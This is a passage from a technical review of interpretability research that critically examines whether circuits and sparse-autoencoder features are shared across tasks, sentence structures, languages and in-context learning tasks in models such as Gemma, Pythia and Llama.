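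### Do features combine the two advantages?

If SAE features matched the units in which a model computes, circuits built from them might both recur across examples and be specific to a task. Li and Subramani tested this on Gemma-2-2B. They used a published JumpReLU SAE for the residual stream after each of the model's 26 layers, giving 425,984 features in total. They held the SAE error fixed, as Marks and colleagues do, and expressed each drop in accuracy as a percentage of the intact model's accuracy on the task.

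| Gemma-2-2B, EAP-IG | Mean Reuse@50% | Mean specificity gap | Mean size of task circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 9.4% | 29.7% | 2,242 |
| SAE features | 17.3% | 28.3% | 226 |

With a tenth as many units, features were about as specific as neurons. They recurred somewhat more often than neurons but far less often than components, whose reuse was at least 91% on every task. Most of the difference from neurons comes from addition, where reuse was 41% for features and 4% for neurons. Over the other five tasks, reuse averaged about 13% for features and 10% for neurons. Larger dictionaries often split one feature into several narrower ones, which could lower reuse, so the researchers repeated the measurement on three tasks with SAEs four times as wide. Reuse stayed the same on two and dropped slightly on addition.

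The features that recur in the addition task matter, since ablating that task's circuit removed all of the model's accuracy on it. For the colour question and the two ARC sets, ablating the task's own circuit reduced accuracy by 55 to 72%, compared with 26 to 31% when the researchers ablated the other tasks' circuits. The average gap includes two tasks that had none. One was Boolean logic, where the intact model was right only 51% of the time on a question with two possible answers, so it had almost no accuracy above chance to lose. The other was the name task, on which the intact model was perfect.

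### Features of the template

In the name task, 256 features appeared in the circuits of at least half the examples, and ablating all of them left accuracy at 100%. But when Li and Subramani instead ablated each example's own top 10% of features, the log-probability of the correct name fell by 12 to 20, so its probability shrank by a factor of at least 160,000. They conclude that the recurring features encode the prompt's template, while the features that select the name differ from example to example.

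The number of features two tasks share can be a misleading measure of whether they share a mechanism. Tasks written in the same sentence frame could share hundreds of features that don't affect the answer. The overlap could also be small between tasks that do share a mechanism, if the features that carry the answer depend on the names or numbers in each prompt.

The experiment supports the template reading but doesn't settle it. An example's own set contained at least about 1,000 features, roughly four times as many as the shared set, and it would include features for the names themselves, which any mechanism needs. Accuracy is also an insensitive measure, because the logit difference can shrink a lot before another name scores higher than the right one. In GPT-2 Small, Kissane and colleagues found three features that activate on repeated names and whose removal lowered the logit difference.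 A fairer comparison would ablate an equally large set from another example of the same task, and measure the logit difference in both cases.

### When general-purpose parts are the finding

Li and Subramani also consider a more positive view of circuits that lack specificity. Training may favour parts that many behaviours can use, and such parts may help a model generalise. In-context learning, for instance, plausibly works because a model can apply the same retrieval operations to material it has never seen. If so, the shared core is worth studying for its own sake.

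Their case study of Llama-3.2-3B shows why the two views are hard to separate. Seventeen components were in all six task circuits. Fourteen were MLP blocks, which they did not analyse further, and three were attention heads. Head 4.10 puts 76% of its attention on the marker that begins the text, which makes it an attention sink, a head that mostly attends to an uninformative token. Head 15.18 puts 74% of its attention on the body of the prompt and attends to the relevant material in very different tasks, with 34% on the digits in addition and 47% on the names in the name task. Head 9.21 divides its attention between the opening marker and the prompt, including the answer labels of multiple-choice questions.

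An overlap count treats all three alike, although head 15.18 looks like a reusable retrieval mechanism and head 4.10 does not. The case study records only where the heads attend. To establish that 15.18 retrieves answers, a researcher would have to predict which tasks do not depend on it. Ablating it should hurt performance on tasks whose answer appears in the prompt but have little effect on tasks whose answer must come from the model's weights. Without such a prediction, general-purpose reuse is hard to distinguish from basic processing that every computation depends on.

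### Different circuits for the same computation

Low overlap can also mislead. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) kept the task fixed and changed only how common the words were. Each prompt contains five random words and a target word, then ten unrelated words, then the first five again, and the model has to repeat the target. They drew the words from four frequency bands, plus a control that mixed the bands in proportion to frequency. They then used ACDC to extract 75 circuits of connections between components, three per condition in each of five Pythia models.

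In every model, circuits from the same frequency band overlapped slightly more than circuits from different bands. In Pythia-1.4B, the Jaccard indices were 0.385 within bands and 0.366 across bands, both far above the 0.014 expected of random circuits that size. The circuits for rare words were also larger in the four larger models, and they transferred better. In Pythia-1.4B, circuits found on less frequent words scored 92.1% on more frequent ones, while the reverse transfer scored 71.7%. Taken alone, these results could suggest that the model has a mechanism specific to rare words.

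To test that conclusion, Makou and colleagues took the connections that appeared in all five conditions and added those that appeared in only one. If the added connections did work particular to their own band, they should help mainly there. The measure is

$$\text{transfer efficiency} = \frac{\text{mean gain in accuracy on the other conditions}}{\text{gain in accuracy on the condition they came from}}$$

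A ratio of 1 between the connections' gain on the other conditions and their gain on the original condition means that they help equally everywhere. Gains of 0.45 and 0.50, for example, would give a ratio of 0.9. The measured ratios ranged from 0.81 in the smallest model to 0.97 in the largest. The small remaining advantage on the original condition was no longer statistically significant when the researchers ablated with averages instead of activations from corrupted prompts. Only 1 to 2% of the supposedly band-specific connections were stable across the repeated extractions.

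In the four larger models, the connections shared by most conditions recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. The researchers could also swap internal activations between the bands without disrupting the computation. They found a similar pattern in a smaller experiment on subject-verb agreement, where the circuits differed in structure but transferred well.

To check whether these tests would miss a real difference, Makou and colleagues trained small transformers on a task with two rules, one for copying from the prompt and one for recalling memorised pairs. A cue indicated which rule applied. Ablations confirmed that six of the trained models used different groups of components for the two rules. In these six models, the same tests found differences in both structure and function.

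When running a circuit, many studies preserve every outgoing connection of a selected component, even though the method chose only a few of them. This raised the apparent accuracy of some of these circuits by up to 85 percentage points and hid the fact that different sets of connections could do the same job.

Before comparing tasks, a researcher should extract the circuit for one task several times. If two extractions on the same kind of input overlap by only 0.385, an overlap of 0.37 between two tasks is no evidence that their mechanisms differ. Makou and colleagues did not test circuits of SAE features, and it is still unknown whether these are equally non-unique.

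### Calibrating overlap across twelve tasks

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Patching*, compared each unit's overlap with a random baseline of its own. They studied 12 tasks in GPT-2 Small and treated each head as the numbers in its value and output matrices. For each task, they collected the gradients of the loss with respect to those numbers over 100 prompts, averaging five paraphrases of each, and found the few directions that account for 95% of the gradients' squared length. If $U_s$ and $U_t$ contain a unit's directions for tasks s and t, and $r_s$ and $r_t$ are how many there are, then

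$$\text{overlap} = \frac{\lVert U_s^{\top} U_t \rVert_F^2}{\min(r_s, r_t)}$$

The overlap is 1 when one set of directions lies entirely within the other. The researchers called an overlap significant if it exceeded 95% of the overlaps between random sets with the same numbers of directions. They then weighted each overlap by the unit's importance to both tasks, and labelled each unit as universal, shared within a family of tasks, or specific to one task.

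This baseline adjusts for the number of directions, but it is very easy to exceed. A head's two matrices contain 98,304 numbers, so two random sets of ten directions have an expected overlap of 10/98,304, or about 0.0001. Almost any shared influence on the gradients would produce more overlap than that, including an influence common to every task.

Zhang and colleagues then ran a more informative causal test. They restricted the residual stream to the directions of each set of units, measured how much the logit difference rose, and compared the results with those for random sets of the same size.

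| Set of units | Comparing numbers (two tasks) | Agreement (three tasks) | Name task | Gender bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal (9) | 0.86 to 0.99 | 1.74 to 1.79 | 0.86 | 4.51 |
| Comparing numbers (2) | 0.32 to 0.40 | −0.06 to −0.02 | −0.50 | −0.06 |
| Agreement (2) | 0.00 to 0.01 | 0.53 to 0.80 | −0.01 | 2.20 |
| Name task (6) | −0.21 to −0.12 | −0.08 to −0.04 | 0.67 | −0.46 |

The nine universal units, all heads in the first three layers, raised the logit difference on every task. The other sets usually raised it most on tasks in their own family, which is better evidence of sharing within a family than overlap alone. But the labels match the effects less closely than the paper suggests. Zhang and colleagues write that the two heads for comparing numbers had no notable effect on the other ten tasks, but their table shows a drop of 0.50 on the name task, more than five standard deviations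 from the random sets. The two agreement units had a larger effect on gender bias than on any agreement task. Logit differences may simply be larger on gender bias, where the universal heads also had their greatest effect, so a fair comparison would require putting all the tasks on one scale.

### Tests for a claim of sharing

A claim that two tasks share a mechanism needs evidence from tasks outside the pair. Suppose the circuits for numerals and months have some features in common. If these features form a shared mechanism, ablating them should damage both tasks but leave the name task mostly intact, and it should do more damage than ablating the same number of similarly active features from the same layers. Researchers must also select the features by their effects on the tasks. In the spatial-reasoning study, languages seemed to share more features when the researchers ranked features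 by how often they were active than when they ranked them by causal attribution.

Even a specific effect doesn't show whether the features play the same role in both tasks. Researchers can test that with a cross-task intervention, in which they edit features found in one task and predict the change in the other. *Successor Heads* included a test of this kind, using features derived mainly from numerals to shift a month's place in the list. Lan and colleagues did a similar test for whole circuits by running one task's circuit on the other task.

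The effect should also have the same sign in both tasks. Many methods rank units by the absolute size of their scores, so a feature that supports the right answer in one task and opposes it in another enters both circuits and raises the overlap. The effect of the heads for comparing numbers reverses in this way on the name task. In *PULSE* (2026), a study of features that mark useful examples in a prompt, 44.1% of the features active in exactly two datasets had mixed signs.

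The sign of a feature's effect has to be measured on each task's own metric, such as the logit of the right answer minus that of a wrong one. A feature that helps the model copy a word raises a different logit for each word. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) found in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* that features tied to such operations rarely push the logits in one consistent direction. Requiring the same logit changes across the whole vocabulary would therefore reject some features that perform the same operation in both tasks.

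## Do different sentence structures and languages share grammatical features?

To choose between "is" and "are", a language model has to detect whether the subject is singular or plural. It needs the same information when several words separate the subject from the verb, and when it chooses verb forms in French or Russian. Researchers can therefore change the sentence structure or the language and check whether the model still uses the same features.

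### Number agreement in four structures

Marks and colleagues built feature circuits in Pythia-70M for four kinds of sentence. Each prompt stops where the verb should come.

| Structure | Prompt | Right verb | Between subject and verb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | The parents | are | nothing |
| Within a relative clause | The athlete that the managers | like | nothing |
| Across a relative clause | The athlete that the managers like | does | a clause |
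| Across a prepositional phrase | The secretaries near the cars | have | a phrase |

They labelled a small circuit for each structure by hand. The circuit for agreement across a relative clause has three main kinds of feature. Noun-number features detect whether the subject is singular or plural. Boundary features respond to the start of a relative clause or prepositional phrase. Verb-form features, in later layers, activate on anything that predicts a particular verb form, and they promote that form.

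Two pathways link these features. In one, features in the embeddings and MLP blocks detect the subject's number and promote matching verbs in general. The other starts the same way, but the boundary features then move the number to the end of the clause, where the model predicts the verb. Since the boundary features scored above zero, they must respond somewhat differently after singular and plural subjects, so their label probably leaves out part of what they carry.

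The circuits for agreement across a relative clause and across a prepositional phrase share over 85% of their features, and many of the same features detect both kinds of boundary. The other two circuits contain many of the same noun-number and verb-form features but overlap less with this pair. Some of that difference is expected, because the subject is the last word in those sentences and the model doesn't have to carry its number to a later word. Some may also come from the threshold, which was 0.2 for those two circuits and 0.1 for the others, so a shared feature with a score of 0.15 would be missing from the circuits with the higher threshold.

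Chance can't explain an 85% overlap between such small circuits when there are so many features to choose from. But this overlap is the only evidence for sharing, since the researchers did not ablate the features from one structure and measure agreement in another. The hand-labelled circuits also leave much of the model's performance unexplained, so the result covers only the strongest features in the mechanism.

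The lower overlap with the other two structures isn't good evidence of separate mechanisms either. The agreement circuits that Makou and colleagues found for common and rare words also differed in structure, yet kept an average of 89.5 to 93.8% of the full model's accuracy.

*Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (Solinsky and Pakhomov, 2026) tested number features by intervention. The study trained new TopK SAEs on Pythia-70M and also found features for plural nouns, plural subjects and plural verb forms, which makes it less likely that these features are a product of one dictionary. Removing the plural features from the subject in prompts such as "the men in the park" made the model produce singular verbs, and the reverse edit made it produce plural ones. Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B gave similar results.

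Features for singular nouns and verbs had less effect. Solinsky and Pakhomov suggest that the model marks the plural and treats the singular as the absence of a mark. The SAEs may instead split the singular into more features, so editing a few leaves most of the signal in place. Solinsky and Pakhomov also found that only some of the features active on plural nouns in Pythia-70M affect the verb.

### Two readings of one sentence

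A garden-path sentence leads the reader towards one structure and then turns out to have another. Most readers who see "After the politician signed the bill" expect a comma next, because they take the bill to be what the politician signed. If the next word is "was", the bill must instead be the subject of a new clause. "The guitarist knew the song" is similarly ambiguous, since it could end there or continue with "was too long".

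Hanna and Mueller (2024), in *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models*, used 24 sentences of each type. They compared the probabilities Pythia-70M assigned to "was" and to a comma or full stop, and used the SAEs and gradient method of Marks and colleagues to find the features behind the model's preference. The circuit had 65 features for the "signed the bill" sentences and 155 for the "knew the song" sentences.

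Most features in the early layers respond to single words, such as "the", and some affected the preferred reading even though they have no obvious connection to it. Features in later layers are more grammatical. One is active where a subordinate clause could end, and another is active on the subjects of clauses such as "the song was too long". A third is active on objects and on nouns after prepositions, which fits the garden-path reading in both types of sentence.

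To test these labels, the researchers set the subject features to a high value at the last noun and the object features to zero, and made matching changes to the features for clause endings. Pythia-70M then predicted "was" after "signed the bill" instead of a comma. Reversing the edit for "knew the song" made the model predict the end of the sentence, and changing the same number of random features had no effect. The results were the same on a larger set of almost 8,000 sentences of each type.

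So features for subjects and objects affect the preferred reading in both structures. The evidence that the structures share particular features is weaker, because the researchers changed the features in groups and did not isolate the object feature that fits both. The circuits are also incomplete. Their faithfulness was 0.20 for "knew the song" and 3.48 for "signed the bill". In the second case, the circuit's preference was more than three times as strong as the full model's, so the circuit probably lacks features that favor the other reading.

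On ambiguous sentences, more than half of the features for each reading were active at the same time, so the model keeps some information about both structures. It could use this information if a later question depended on which structure was correct.

### A question about the same sentence

Hanna and Mueller tested this with comprehension questions. "The boy fed the chicken smiled" means that the boy who was given the chicken smiled, so the correct answer is yes to "Did the boy smile?" and no to "Did the boy feed the chicken?" Pythia-70M scored exactly 50% on such questions, so the researchers turned to Gemma-2-2B, which scored 83.3% on the "knew the song" sentences and 70.9% on the "signed the bill" sentences.

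The features that Gemma used to answer the questions barely overlapped with those it had used to predict the next word of the unfinished sentence (0% for one type of sentence and 0.2% for the other). The most important features for the questions had little to do with sentence structure. Many simply promoted "Yes" or "No", including some that are active on phrases such as "Certainly" and "Of course".

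The overlap figures may overstate the failure. The metric was the probability of "Yes" minus that of "No", and each sentence had one question with the answer "Yes" and one with the answer "No". A feature that helped the model understand the sentence would raise the metric on one question and lower it on the other, so averaging over both could hide the feature's effect. The circuits for next-word prediction were also far from complete in Gemma, with faithfulness scores of 0.07 and 0.23.

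The interventions avoid the cancellation problem because their effect is measured by the number of correct answers. Hanna and Mueller strengthened the subject features and removed the object features, which should have helped the model answer correctly, and then did the opposite. Accuracy changed little either way. They also ablated the ten features that most favoured each reading. Each type of sentence had 48 questions, and ablating features found on one type changed the score on that type by at most one answer. Ablating features found on a third type of sentence had the largest effect, raising the score on the "signed the bill" questions by four answers or lowering it by five.

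The same kinds of features did affect Gemma's next-word predictions, so the lack of an effect on the questions isn't because the features never matter. On the "signed the bill" sentences, the intervention reversed Gemma's preference. The result is less clear for "knew the song" because both tested continuations were very improbable after the intervention.

The overlap and the interventions therefore both indicate that Gemma makes little use of these features when it answers. This finding is better supported than the 85% overlap between agreement circuits, which no intervention backs up. Hanna and Mueller say they can't rule out that Gemma uses grammatical features the circuits missed. Still, the features the model used didn't fit well with what a person would probably expect, which is that both tasks depend on the same understanding of the sentence.

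### Grammatical features in 23 languages

Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, compared features across languages instead of sentence structures. They studied Llama-3-8B, whose training text was more than 90% English, and Aya-23-8B, which its developers built for 23 languages. The sentences came from a collection in those 23 languages with labels for concepts such as number, gender, tense and case. The method has four steps:

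1. For each concept and language, train a linear probe to recognise the concept from the residual stream in the model's middle layer.
2. Train an SAE on the same layer.
3. Score each feature by its effect on the probe's output, using integrated gradients.
4. Keep the 32 features with the largest effects and compare the lists across languages.

For some concepts, the Jaccard overlap between languages reached 50%, which means that two lists of 32 features had about 21 in common. Random lists from a dictionary of this size would usually have none in common. One feature was on the list for all 15 languages that mark grammatical gender. Llama and Aya had similar overlap for most concepts, even though Llama's training text was mostly English.

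The researchers also compared different concepts to help show whether the shared features are specific to a concept. On average, two concepts shared 13.9% of their multilingual features. Singular number and masculine gender shared 40.6%, but many languages express these together, as French does in "il". The comparison pools the languages, so its figures aren't quite comparable with the 50%, but most of the shared features don't seem to respond to grammar in general.

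The SAEs may have made the languages look more alike than they are. They were trained mostly on English text, so a feature used only for Turkish would rarely have been active, and the SAEs would have been less likely to learn it. If they didn't, its contribution would be part of the SAE error. In Llama, replacing the activations with the SAE's reconstruction preserved 93% of the model's predictive performance on English, but 85% on Turkish and 81% on Chinese, relative to a baseline of setting the activations to zero.

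Brinkmann and colleagues then ablated features to see what the probes relied on. When they removed every feature that was on the list for at least two languages, the average accuracy of Llama's probes fell to 61%. Removing only the most widely shared quarter of these features lowered it to 64%, so that quarter accounts for most of the effect. The paper describes the result as near chance. If the probes chose between two equally common answers, though, guessing would score 50%, which would mean some information about the concepts remained.

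The ablation shows that one set of features supports the probes in many languages, but not that the model uses those features to generate text. Brinkmann and colleagues noticed that some features with a large effect on a probe had much less effect on the generated text. Hanna and Mueller give a rough idea of the overlap between probe and circuit features in Pythia-70M. The most important features for a probe they trained to read sentence structure included about 35 to 45% of the circuit's features in two of the later layers.

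Brinkmann and colleagues tested the model's output with a translation task in English, French, German and Turkish. They chose one shared feature for each concept and set it to a multiple of its highest observed activation while the model translated. This often changed the tense, number or gender of the translation and rarely changed the other concepts. For some concepts, a single feature wasn't enough. The researchers also had to adjust the strength for each concept and language, and some translations became nonsense.

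The study therefore supports shared grammatical features with evidence of overlap across up to 23 languages and with interventions on translation in four. The translation evidence also depends on the probes, because the study used them to judge whether a translation had changed.

### Learning in one language and testing in another

*Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a survey, recommends checking whether a matched feature keeps its predicted effect in each language. It also warns against extending existing results to all languages with little training text or very different word forms. In *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models*, Boguraev, Nakai and colleagues (2026) ran a test of this kind in 15 languages and four models, but used directions learned from labelled examples instead of SAE features.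 One of their reasons is that SAEs find interpretable features even in untrained models.

Their method takes a pair of sentences such as "The man near the cabinet" and "The men near the cabinet". If b and s are the activations for the two sentences, it learns a direction a, of length 1, such that the edit

$$b' = b + (s \cdot a - b \cdot a)\,a$$

makes the model continue the first sentence as though it were the second. Suppose b measures 0.2 along the direction and s measures 1.5. The edit adds 1.3 in that direction and leaves everything at right angles to it unchanged. The researchers learn the direction in English and then use it to edit, say, an Italian sentence. If the Italian verb changes from "è" to "sono", the two languages share a direction that controls number.

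They tested number agreement, the gender of pronouns, and questions with a missing object, as in "I know what she saw". Not every language has all three constructions, but seven languages were in every test. In all four models, directions learned in one language worked in others significantly better than in two controls. One control paired the same sentences with unrelated words as answers, and the other applied each direction to the other two constructions. The second control tests whether a direction is specific to its construction, because one that merely disrupted the model or controlled grammar in general should have affected the other two as well.

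The transfer was weaker between languages with less similar grammar. This held for all three constructions at every position the researchers tested. For the two kinds of agreement, this effect was sometimes stronger in larger models. Whether two languages belonged to the same family predicted transfer less consistently.

This evidence comes from interventions and doesn't count shared features. It supports Brinkmann and colleagues' main conclusion without relying on an SAE's dictionary, and it also shows that sharing is a matter of degree. But a learned direction is labeled only by the contrast the researchers chose in advance, so it can't reveal an unexpected feature that two languages share.

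### Shared meaning and language-specific output

In 2025, Anthropic researchers used attribution graphs to study how the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku completes the sentence 'The opposite of "small" is' in English, French and Chinese. The example concerns the meaning of words rather than grammar, but it separates what is shared across languages from what is specific to one.

The three graphs had a similar structure. Some features represented the operation of finding an opposite, and others represented smallness. Together they led to features for largeness. All these features worked across languages. Separate features detected the prompt's language, partly from the opening quotation mark, and led to the word for "large" in that language.

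The researchers counted 27 features in the multilingual part. Twenty of them (74%) were active on all three prompts, but only ten (37%) were influential enough to remain in all three graphs after the researchers removed the weaker features.

Interventions gave stronger evidence of sharing. The researchers replaced the "opposite" features with "synonym" features taken from an English prompt, and the model then gave a synonym of "small" in whichever language the prompt used. Replacing the features for smallness with features for heat produced the opposite of "hot" in each language. Replacing the language features changed the language of the answer but not its meaning. The synonym features had to be about four times as active as normal to change the answer, which took the model outside its usual range. The strength needed was similar in all three languages, which suggests that the features had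 the same role in each.

To see whether the pattern was more general, the researchers compared the features active on paragraphs and their translations. The overlap was highest in the middle layers and low at both ends of the model. Claude 3.5 Haiku had more overlap than a smaller model, especially between languages with different writing systems. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) is consistent with the middle layers sharing features across languages and the outer layers being more language-specific. It found that editing a small set of language features in the final layers was enough to change the output language.

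Shared features can affect some languages more than others. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, the multilingual features for "large" often had a stronger direct effect on the English word than on its French or Chinese equivalent, which depended more on language-specific features.

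## Do in-context learning tasks share features?

A language model doing in-context learning infers a task from examples in its prompt. Given "hot → cold, big → small, fast →", for instance, it should answer "slow". Researchers can write prompts for many tasks in the same format, so that the prompts differ only in their words and in how each input relates to its output. Features that represent the format should therefore matter in every task, while features that represent the relation should matter only in some.

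### Task vectors

Two research groups independently found that they could extract a model's representation of such a task as a single vector. To compute this task vector, a researcher averages the residual stream at the arrows:

$$v = \frac{1}{|P|} \sum_{p \in P} x_p$$

Here P is the set of arrow positions in many prompts for one task, and $x_p$ is the residual stream at position p in a chosen layer. Averaging removes most of the information specific to each word pair. Adding v to the residual stream at the arrow in a prompt with no examples, such as "fast →", can make the model answer "slow".

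Comparing the vectors for two tasks doesn't show what the tasks share. The vectors may be similar because both tasks involve translation, or just because both prompts have an arrow at that position. *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuits For Studying In-Context Learning* (Kharlapenko, Shabalin et al., 2025) therefore splits task vectors into SAE features. The paper uses Gemma-1 2B, an open model from Google with 18 layers and about 30 times as many parameters as Pythia-70M. Its 23 tasks include recalling facts about people and places, changing a word's grammatical form, giving antonyms, translating words between English and three other languages, and picking an item from a list.

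### Cleaning a task vector

Passing a task vector through an SAE's encoder gave poor results. On average it activated more than ten features, most of them irrelevant to the task, and the reconstruction had less effect on the model than the original vector. One reason is that the SAE learned from activations at single tokens, while a task vector is an average over many. Kharlapenko and colleagues developed an algorithm called Task Vector Cleaning, which chooses features by their effect on the model's answers:

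1. Compute the task vector v from prompts with 16 examples each.
2. Encode v with the SAE, and use the feature activations as starting weights θ.
3. Decode θ into a vector $v_\theta$ and add it at the arrow in 24 bare prompts.
4. Calculate the loss on the right answers, plus a penalty on the weights:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\log p(\text{right answers} \mid v_\theta) + \lambda \lVert \theta \rVert_1$$

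5. Adjust θ to reduce this total, and repeat from step 3 until the number of active features has stayed the same for 50 steps.

With λ = 0.01, a feature with a weight of 8 adds 0.08 to the total, so keeping it helps only if it lowers the loss on the answers by more than that. On Gemma-1 2B, the algorithm took about 40 seconds per task and removed about 70% of the features without losing the vector's effect on the answers. It also worked on Phi-3 and two Gemma 2 models.

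The algorithm tends to select features that help on prompts without examples, and these may differ from the features the model uses when it has examples. The selected features therefore needed further tests.

### Features that execute a task

Many of the remaining features are active just before the model completes a task, so Kharlapenko and colleagues call them execution features. The one for antonyms is active on "and" in phrases such as "hot and cold". Another is active before the English version in phrases such as "joie de vivre (joy of life)". In prompts with examples, 89.8% of the execution features' total activation was at the arrows. Some activity there was guaranteed because the starting weights came from the arrows, but the features could have been just as active elsewhere.

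To see which tasks each feature helps with, the researchers added one feature at a time to the arrow in bare prompts for every task. Most features helped with only one task. The others helped with closely related tasks, and translation features had at least some effect on all the translation tasks. One of these is a general feature for translating from English into a foreign language, so the task needs a second feature to specify which language. Claude 3.5 Haiku similarly has separate features for the meaning of a word and the language of the answer.

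The main chart of these results makes the features look somewhat more task-specific than they are, because the researchers rescaled the effects for each task, set small values to zero and left out features with little effect on any task.

They also subtracted features at the arrows in prompts with 32 examples. The effects were much less specific than when they added features, and features with no clear connection to a task also lowered accuracy. Subtracting too much of any feature can damage the model in general, which may explain part of this. The two experiments also differ in that adding a feature tests whether it can start a task, while subtracting it tests whether the model depends on it when the prompt contains examples.

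### Larger feature circuits

To find out what the model depends on in full prompts, Kharlapenko and colleagues adapted the feature-circuit method of Marks and colleagues. They made four main changes:

- They grouped token positions by role. A feature's effects at all the arrows count as one node, and its effects at all the outputs count as another. This solves the problem of matching positions between prompts of different lengths.
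- They measured the model's predictions for every example except the first, instead of only the last one. When they used only the last, task features often appeared to hurt the earlier predictions, perhaps because features that copy from the prompt mattered more for the last answer.
- They replaced the SAEs for MLP blocks with transcoders, which are sparse networks trained to imitate what an MLP block computes from its input.
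- They searched only layers 10 to 17. Earlier layers mostly process individual tokens, and the gradient estimates there were less accurate.

Circuits of 500 nodes had an average faithfulness of 0.6. The researchers had to remove several hundred features to disrupt a task, whereas removing tens of features had been enough in Pythia-70M. They often saw several features competing for the same role, which would make each one easier to replace.

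For each task, they then removed the most important nodes until faithfulness fell to 0.3 and measured the damage to the other tasks. The damage was mostly limited to the original task. The exceptions were again closely related tasks, such as different translation tasks, or naming the language of a person and the language of a place.

This is better evidence of specificity than the steering tests because it comes from prompts with examples. All 23 tasks use the same format, so removing format features should have damaged all of them. The most important nodes therefore can't be mainly format features, unlike the features that recurred in the name task, which Li and Subramani attributed to the task's template. But the search left out the early layers, where format features may be more common.

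### Features that detect a task

The circuits also contained a second kind of feature, called detection features, which are active when an example completes a task. The outputs accounted for 96.8% of their activation. In ordinary text, one is active on country names and another on gerunds, such as "sending" in "by sending". Detection features worked best in layer 11, just before the execution features in layer 12. Adding a detection feature to the output of a made-up example usually helped with one task or a few similar ones.

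Kharlapenko and colleagues then tested whether detection features activate execution features. For each task, they picked the detection feature and the execution feature with the strongest steering effects. They removed the detection feature and measured how much every task's execution feature weakened. They held the attention patterns (where each head attends) fixed, so any change had to come from the information the heads moved or from what the MLP blocks computed.

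Removing a detection feature substantially weakened the execution feature for the same task. For translation tasks, it also weakened the execution features for other translation tasks. The effect was unusually weak for naming professions and forming gerunds. For some tasks, the dictionary had split detection into several narrow features, such as one for journalism, which may explain the result for professions. This explanation is less likely for gerunds, which have a clear detection feature.

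Several of these features seem to represent the kind of answer rather than the operation that produces it. The country feature is active on "Croatia" even when no landmark comes before it, and one execution feature is active wherever a gerund comes next. Two tasks could therefore share a feature because they have the same kind of answer, even if the model finds those answers in different ways. This might be why the two tasks with languages as answers overlapped.

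### Functions and concepts in three dictionaries

In July 2026, Hoang and colleagues compared tasks that have less in common. They distinguish concept features, which represent fixed information such as a city's country, from function features, which support an operation on whatever the prompt supplies. (Their own terms are "value-like" and "pointer-like".) They looked for function features in Gemma-2-2B with four tasks:

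- Copying: find where a sequence of random words occurred earlier and give the word that followed it.
- Word labels: give the label that the prompt has assigned to certain words.
- Rules: complete a rule about invented words, such as "every storpist is a stopin".
- Translation: translate a word after a few examples.

Each task had 50,000 prompts that the model answered correctly, divided into 1,000 families. The prompts in a family shared a template, a set of examples or a set of labels. The researchers kept a feature if it was active at the last token in at least 90% of all prompts. It also had to be active there in at least 90% of the prompts within at least 90% of the families. This rule excludes features for particular words, but it would include a feature that is active on almost any text.

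They applied the rule to a ReLU SAE, a TopK SAE, and a Matryoshka SAE, which learns smaller dictionaries nested inside a larger one. All three were trained on the same layer and have 65,536 features each. The table gives the highest overlap they reported for each SAE. The numbers of shared features are calculated from the Jaccard index and the set sizes.

| SAE | Tasks | Features selected | Shared | Jaccard index |
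|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | word labels and rules | 25 and 78 | 12 | 0.13 |
| TopK | copying and word labels | 5 and 9 | 4 | 0.40 |
| Matryoshka | word labels and translation | 14 and 16 | 8 | 0.36 |

The model, layer and tasks were the same throughout, so the measured sharing depends on the type of SAE. Part of the difference comes from the sizes of the sets. The index for sets of 25 and 78 can't exceed 0.32, and the 12 features they share make up almost half of the smaller set. Size doesn't explain all of the difference, though, because both SAEs gave five copying features. With the TopK SAE, four of these were also in the set for word labels. With the ReLU SAE, at most three could have been, since no pair of its sets had an index above 0.13.

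None of the features for the four tasks appeared in a set selected for factual recall. That set contains concept features that represent a city's country, so transferring their values from a prompt about Tokyo to one about Paris should make the model answer "Japan". In the ReLU SAE, the set has 12,900 features, about a fifth of the dictionary. If 78 features were chosen at random, about 15 would be in the set, so small set sizes alone don't explain the lack of overlap. The selection methods may have contributed, however, because the task features were selected for being active whatever the words are, and the factual recall features for distinguishing one country from another.

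Hoang and colleagues also removed all the selected features for a task at the last token, while keeping the SAE error. As a control, they removed the same number of other features with similar activity. The table gives accuracy without the selected features, followed by the average for the controls. Accuracy started at 100% because they had kept only prompts that the model answered correctly.

| Task | ReLU | TopK | Matryoshka |
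|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | 95.7% / 98.3% | 65.1% / 95.7% | 64.3% / 95.8% |
| Word labels | 76.5% / 93.4% | 18.4% / 93.6% | 19.9% / 94.7% |
| Rules | 71.3% / 94.4% | 47.1% / 95.7% | 17.9% / 92.1% |
| Translation | 89.9% / 98.7% | 72.9% / 98.2% | 66.0% / 97.5% |

Removing the selected features had a larger effect than removing the controls in every case, so the sets don't consist only of features that are always active. Removing the ReLU features had the smallest effect on every task. On the rules task, removing 78 of them left accuracy at 71.3%, while removing 20 Matryoshka features left it at 17.9%. The ReLU sets probably miss more of what the model uses, so their low overlap is weak evidence that the tasks share little.

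These ablations don't isolate the four TopK features that copying and word labels share, so they don't show whether both tasks depend on those features.

Across all tasks and SAEs, only three of the 239 function features pushed the logits in a single direction. This fits the steering results from Gemma-1 2B. An execution feature can add the same vector each time and still promote different words, because later layers combine it with the input.

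### Shared features with opposite signs

*PULSE*, the September 2026 study of features that mark useful examples in a prompt, used four classification datasets: news topics, emotions in dialogue, and opinions in restaurant and laptop reviews. For each of 64 queries per dataset, the researchers sampled 32 sets of examples and compared them in pairs. They measured the difference in usefulness, ΔU, by how much each set improved the model's preference for the right label. They also measured the difference in each feature's average activation, $\Delta A_j$. Over n pairs, a feature's score is approximately

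$$S_j = \frac{\sum \Delta U \, \Delta A_j}{n \sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(\Delta A_j)}}$$

A positive score means the feature tends to be more active with useful examples, and a negative score means it tends to be less active. In Gemma-2-2B, the researchers kept the 512 most positive and 512 most negative of 16,384 features for each dataset.

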